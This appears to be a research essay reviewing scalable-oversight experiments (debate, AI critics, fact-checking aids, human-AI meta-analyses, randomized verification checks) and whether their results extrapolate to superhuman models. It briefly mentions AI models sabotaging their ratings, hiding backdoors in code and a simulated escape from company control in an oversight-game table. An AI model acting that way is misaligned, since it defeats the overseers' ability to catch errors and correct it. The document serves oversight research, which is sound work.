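- A bare verdict with a confidence level is a weaker opponent than a consultant who argues for its answer. Jain and colleagues don't report a significant advantage over the version with reasoning and a verdict.
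- The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so people were already better than it without help. They were not overseeing a stronger model on this part of the task.
- On the full set of 1,918 sentences, people with help still did worse than the fact-checker, which was right 87.7% of the time. The combined system reached 91.3% because it used people's answers only where the fact-checker was unsure.
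- The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided people had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly worse.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a method closer to debate. On questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was low, they showed people the two answers it rated most likely, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone, a lead of less than one question on the 122-question test.

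The gain came mostly from people accepting the model's correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the suggestions were right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. Xu and colleagues had no group that saw the model argue only for its preferred answer, so they can't tell whether showing a second answer helped.

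## What do these experiments imply for overseeing superhuman models?

Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 40% of the questions in a test and defers to the model on the rest. She improves on the model only by correcting answers it gets wrong, so her margin over it depends on how often it errs on that 40%. In the table, the model improves from row to row while what she knows stays the same. The error rates are invented, and they fall more slowly on the questions she doesn't know, which are probably harder.

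| Model's errors on questions she knows | Model's errors on the other 60% | Model alone | Model with overseer | Margin (points) | Share of the model's errors she corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 54% | 70% | 16 | 35% |
| 20% | 40% | 68% | 76% | 8 | 25% |
| 5% | 30% | 80% | 82% | 2 | 10% |
| 1% | 20% | 87.6% | 88% | 0.4 | 3% |

If a lab repeated this test with each new model, the combined score would rise every time, even as the overseer's contribution shrank to almost nothing.

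A shrinking margin isn't in itself a bad sign, because any protocol adds fewer points when the model makes fewer errors. Even a perfect protocol could add only 12.4 points in the last row. If the model's errors had fallen at the same rate on questions the overseer can answer and questions she can't, she would still be correcting 35% of them. The share she corrects drops sharply because the model learns what she knows faster than it learns the rest. On questions that no human can answer, that share is zero from the start, so a success that depends on this margin can't be extrapolated to those questions.

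A result is more likely to carry over to superhuman models if overseers used a method that doesn't require them to know the answer already, such as running a program to check a critic's claim that it fails on a certain input. But a more capable model may make subtler errors or defend them better, so it matters how overseers' success changes as the gap between them and the model widens.

### What happens when the model is the stronger partner

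Most of the evidence comes from experiments with ordinary decision aids. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) quantifies the pattern that Recchia and colleagues mention by combining 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the stronger partner when that partner was the human, but 0.54 worse when it was the AI.

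An overseer who overrode the AI only when she knew the answer would never do worse than the AI. People in these experiments evidently overrode many of the AI's right answers, so a real overseer can do worse than the AI.

One experiment in the review used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI was equally accurate on two of them, but people were more accurate on one than on the other. The last column is the share of cases in which at least one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right if their errors were independent.

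| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. A simpler possible explanation of the bird result is that people who recognise most birds keep their own answers for those and defer to the AI on the rest. On the hotel reviews, correcting for guessing implies that people knew only about 10% of the answers. Answering those and deferring to the AI on the rest would have scored about 76%, so overriding the AI on other reviews lowered their score by about seven points. An overseer of a superhuman model would know as few of the answers as the people judging the hotel reviews, or fewer.

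The pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine newer experiments, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 results allowed a comparison with whichever of the two did better alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse.

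These averages don't show that oversight protocols must fail. In the earlier review, over 95% of the systems gave people the AI's input and let them make the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In the newer review, dividing the work was associated with better results, though the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways. Debate also divides the work, since the debaters look for flaws and the judge only has to check them.

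### Does debate hold up as the gap grows?

Engels and colleagues directly studied the gap in ability between overseer and model, using language models in every role. In each of four games, a weaker model tried to stop a stronger one from misbehaving. The researchers estimated how often the weaker side would succeed against a model 400 Elo points above it, a difference that in chess would give the stronger player ten-to-one odds. The estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next.

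| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden culprit | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape a company's control | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge guessing at random gets half the debates right, while a player acting at random almost never wins the other games. Debate was barely better than chance at this gap.

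The trends behind the estimate are more encouraging. More capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. If the same held for people, a human judge would do about as well with more capable debaters as with current ones.

A more capable judge also knows more answers. The main debate results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and a judge that doesn't share a misconception can pick the right side without following the debate. Judges also improved on the hidden QuALITY stories, where knowledge should matter less, but they hardly improved on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The ratings don't separate knowledge from skill at judging. The debating models were also instructed to argue for a side, and models trained to win might be harder to judge.

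In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the debater was more capable than the judge in all five pairings, but debate helped only in the three where the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims. This suggests that the size of the capability gap doesn't determine whether debate works.

Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, judges in the two pairings where debate failed did their own checking in 61% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 53% with one. In the three pairings where debate succeeded, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of cases, with or without a critic.

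With a human judge, the critic's advantage should become easier to obtain as models improve, because a better model is usually a better critic. However, it may become harder for the judge to check the critic's claims. A critic can give a programmer an input that crashes a program, but there may be no equivalent for a flaw in a research plan that only the critic understands.

The evidence for this explanation is still weak. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions were either both met or both unmet in each pairing, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's verdict ended up within three points of the critic's score. A judge who copied the critic would score the same, so the evidence that the judges were overseeing anything has to come from the records of their checking. The critics also had no reason to mislead the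 judges.

### Should experiments remove what people know?

So far, overseers' knowledge has been a nuisance to control for. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, regard it as a resource. In their fact-checking experiment, using people's unaided answers for just the sentences the AI was least sure about raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. (They chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.)

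They expect people to remain useful even if AI becomes the better rater overall. AI ability is uneven, so people may keep some knowledge and skills that models lack. They argue that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about what people want. They also point out that a capable model might sabotage its ratings, which is a reason to keep people involved regardless of what they know.

Whether an overseer's advantage lasts depends on the kind of knowledge.

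The argument that people will lose their knowledge advantage is strongest for public facts, the kind that exam questions test, because models learn from the same books as people. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than the majority vote of ordinary participants across a mixture of tasks. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, compared with about 15% if their errors had been independent. Choosing between their answers according to confidence improved accuracy by 0.4 points over the model alone, far too little for the study to distinguish from chance.

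**Practical experience.** In the same study, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone and signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. It's unclear how long people will keep their lead, since fraud is also well documented in writing. Their lead is also hard to use, because the model's confidence on the deception tasks didn't help predict when it was wrong, and so when to ask a person.

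Some of what overseers know is private or local. A nurse may know that a patient stopped taking a tablet last week and reject a treatment plan that assumes the patient still takes it. A more capable model would make the same wrong assumption if nobody had told it. But the nurse can remove her advantage by telling the model, so this kind of advantage lasts only where people don't think to mention something or can't easily put it into words.

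People who know their own aims can reject a plan with the wrong goal, but this knowledge doesn't help them find the flaw in a plan whose goal is right. For example, someone planning her retirement may know that she would rather live near her sister than have a larger pension. A model can predict this preference, but she has the final say on it. Whether a 40-page investment plan will leave her enough money to move is a factual question, and she may know nothing about it.

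The concern about sabotage is different because it requires people to judge independently of the model, but not to know more than it does. Help from a model can undermine that independence. When Shi and colleagues asked people about detailed but unsafe plans for an AI agent, accuracy was 89.7% without help and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the kind of help. The comparison was observational, but such a drop would be worrying because unsafe plans are what overseers most need to catch.

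The two sides mostly have different purposes. Someone running a real system should use everything its overseers know, but someone testing whether a protocol would work on superhuman models should keep public facts out of the result, because knowledge of those facts is most likely to stop helping. Researchers should study overseers' aims and private facts in separate experiments. For example, they could give overseers a page of facts that the model hasn't seen, then measure how often the overseers notice that the model's plan conflicts with one of those facts.

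### Does ignorance in the laboratory resemble a superhuman gap?

When researchers remove public facts, they deliberately make the overseer ignorant, often by hiding a text from her. Jiang and colleagues call this information gap "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry". A debater can supply the missing text with a verified quotation, but a judge facing a superhuman model's argument might read every word and still not see which step is wrong.

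Jiang and colleagues used language models as judges. They hid no text from the judges and instead used expert-level questions that were too hard for them. After a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking one of the two answers at random. Experiments that hide text from judges have generally given much better results.

Judges did better, answering correctly 62.1% of the time, with a cooperative protocol in which the two models look for the specific point they disagree about and either can adopt the other's answer. But the paper's theory predicts that when the models usually reach agreement, accuracy depends mainly on the models and only weakly on the judge. Two honest models may have corrected each other, which would be useful but isn't evidence that a weak judge can oversee them. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest.

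Hiding a text from the overseer is a fair way to simulate a model with a superhuman ability to find evidence. It does not simulate a model whose advantage lies in reasoning that nobody can check with a quotation or a test. Whether a laboratory result applies to superhuman models may therefore depend more on what the overseer can check than on how far the model is ahead.

### Checks that work however capable the model is

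*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when a person with limited time can rely on such checks. One of its examples is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a model states that the product of two large matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the overseer picks a random column *x* of zeros and ones and tests whether

*A(Bx) = Cx*

This takes far less arithmetic. If *C* is wrong, the test fails for at least half of all possible columns. The model commits to *C* before she picks a column, so no amount of ability helps it pass a wrong answer. The chance that a wrong answer passes five tests is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%.

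People also make slips. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a test carried out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the overseer carries it out correctly. Even if every botched test lets the claim through, a false claim passes with probability at most

*1 − c(1 − q)*

The overseer multiplies these limits, one for each test, and accepts the claim once the product is below the risk she is willing to take. Each additional test protects her better against false claims but also gives her another chance to reject a true one.

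In the paper's example, the overseer wants to accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of right ones. The figures below are the guarantees for the same total effort.

| Method | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the matrices directly | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five tests meet both targets, but that result depends on assumptions about how demanding each job is for a person. If direct multiplication were somewhat easier, it would meet both targets too. The paper's simulations used only language models, so nobody has yet measured these slip rates in people.

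Random checks are less useful when an error can be found in only one place. The paper's other example is a conference schedule that must not put a speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule has 100 such requirements and breaks one, a random check finds the problem with probability 1/100. Even an overseer who never makes a mistake would need 299 random checks to bring her risk of missing it below 5%, while checking every requirement in turn would take 100. The matrix test is efficient because a single wrong number anywhere affects half of the possible tests. One bad step in a long argument is more like the broken requirement, in that most random checks would miss it.

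The overseer also needs a complete list of what to check, and must write it before the model can influence it. She can do this for a schedule, but probably not for a claim that a new drug is safe. Splitting an argument into steps doesn't guarantee that people can judge each one. The paper describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps and the combined verdict was unreliable.

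Where the conditions hold, the proof covers superhuman models too, so researchers don't need to extrapolate from weaker ones. They still need to find out how often people make mistakes, including when a model's replies are designed to confuse them.

### An experiment that could support extrapolation

For most claims there is no such proof, so the best available evidence would be a trend in the uninformed error-catching rate as models become more capable. Researchers could measure this by having the same overseers judge models of increasing ability. Engels and colleagues come closest to this, but their overseers were models, and their ratings don't show what each overseer already knew.

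The plot should also show how often uninformed overseers reject right answers, because growing suspicion would make them reject both right and wrong answers more often. The table below uses the difference between the two rates.

| Pattern as models improve | Likely explanation | Can it be extrapolated? |
|---|---|---|
| The team's lead over the model shrinks, and uninformed overseers reject right and wrong answers equally often | Overseers relied on what they knew | No |
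| Uninformed overseers reject wrong answers more often, but the difference narrows | Errors are becoming subtler, or the model defends them better | Only as a warning |
| The difference stays the same or grows | The protocol helps overseers find errors | Cautiously, to similar questions |

To keep overseers "fixed" across models, researchers should draw people from one pool and randomly assign them to models during the same few weeks. If the same people were tested on one model after another, they would improve with practice, as the fact-checkers did in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. Researchers would also need to ask at least a random half of the overseers for their initial answers to identify who was uninformed.

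A better model also makes different mistakes. If overseers catch fewer of them, the remaining errors may be harder to spot, or the model may be arguing more persuasively. To separate these explanations, researchers could include some questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. If overseers catch a smaller share of those errors when the model is better, that would suggest it is more persuasive. The share they catch of each model's own errors is still the measure that matters in practice, since those are the errors an overseer would face.

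Such an experiment would be large but feasible. With five models, two protocols and 190 useful judgments for each combination, it would need 1,900 useful judgments. If each model gets half of its questions wrong, and overseers don't know the answers to 60% of those, getting that many would take about 6,300 judgments in total. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid for 20 minutes of web research, that would cost about $110,000. For each protocol, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 13 points in the catch rate between the weakest model and the strongest. It would need more judgments if many overseers saw the same errors.

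Researchers can extend the plot only as far as they have an answer key. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert answers to become harder to collect as AI improves, and at some point nobody will be able to tell which of the model's answers are wrong. Researchers could extend the range with questions whose answers a computer can verify, or whose answers become known later, but these questions may be easier to oversee than the rest.

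The straight line on the plot could also bend beyond the last model tested. Engels and colleagues expect such bends because their model of ability has a floor, below which a player can't cope with the task, and a ceiling, above which more ability makes no difference. A human judge who follows today's debates might reach that floor suddenly when the arguments become too difficult. Researchers can partly test for this by leaving out the strongest model, predicting its catch rate from the others and publishing the prediction before collecting data on it. If the prediction fails, they shouldn't rely on the same trend for models whose answers they can't check.
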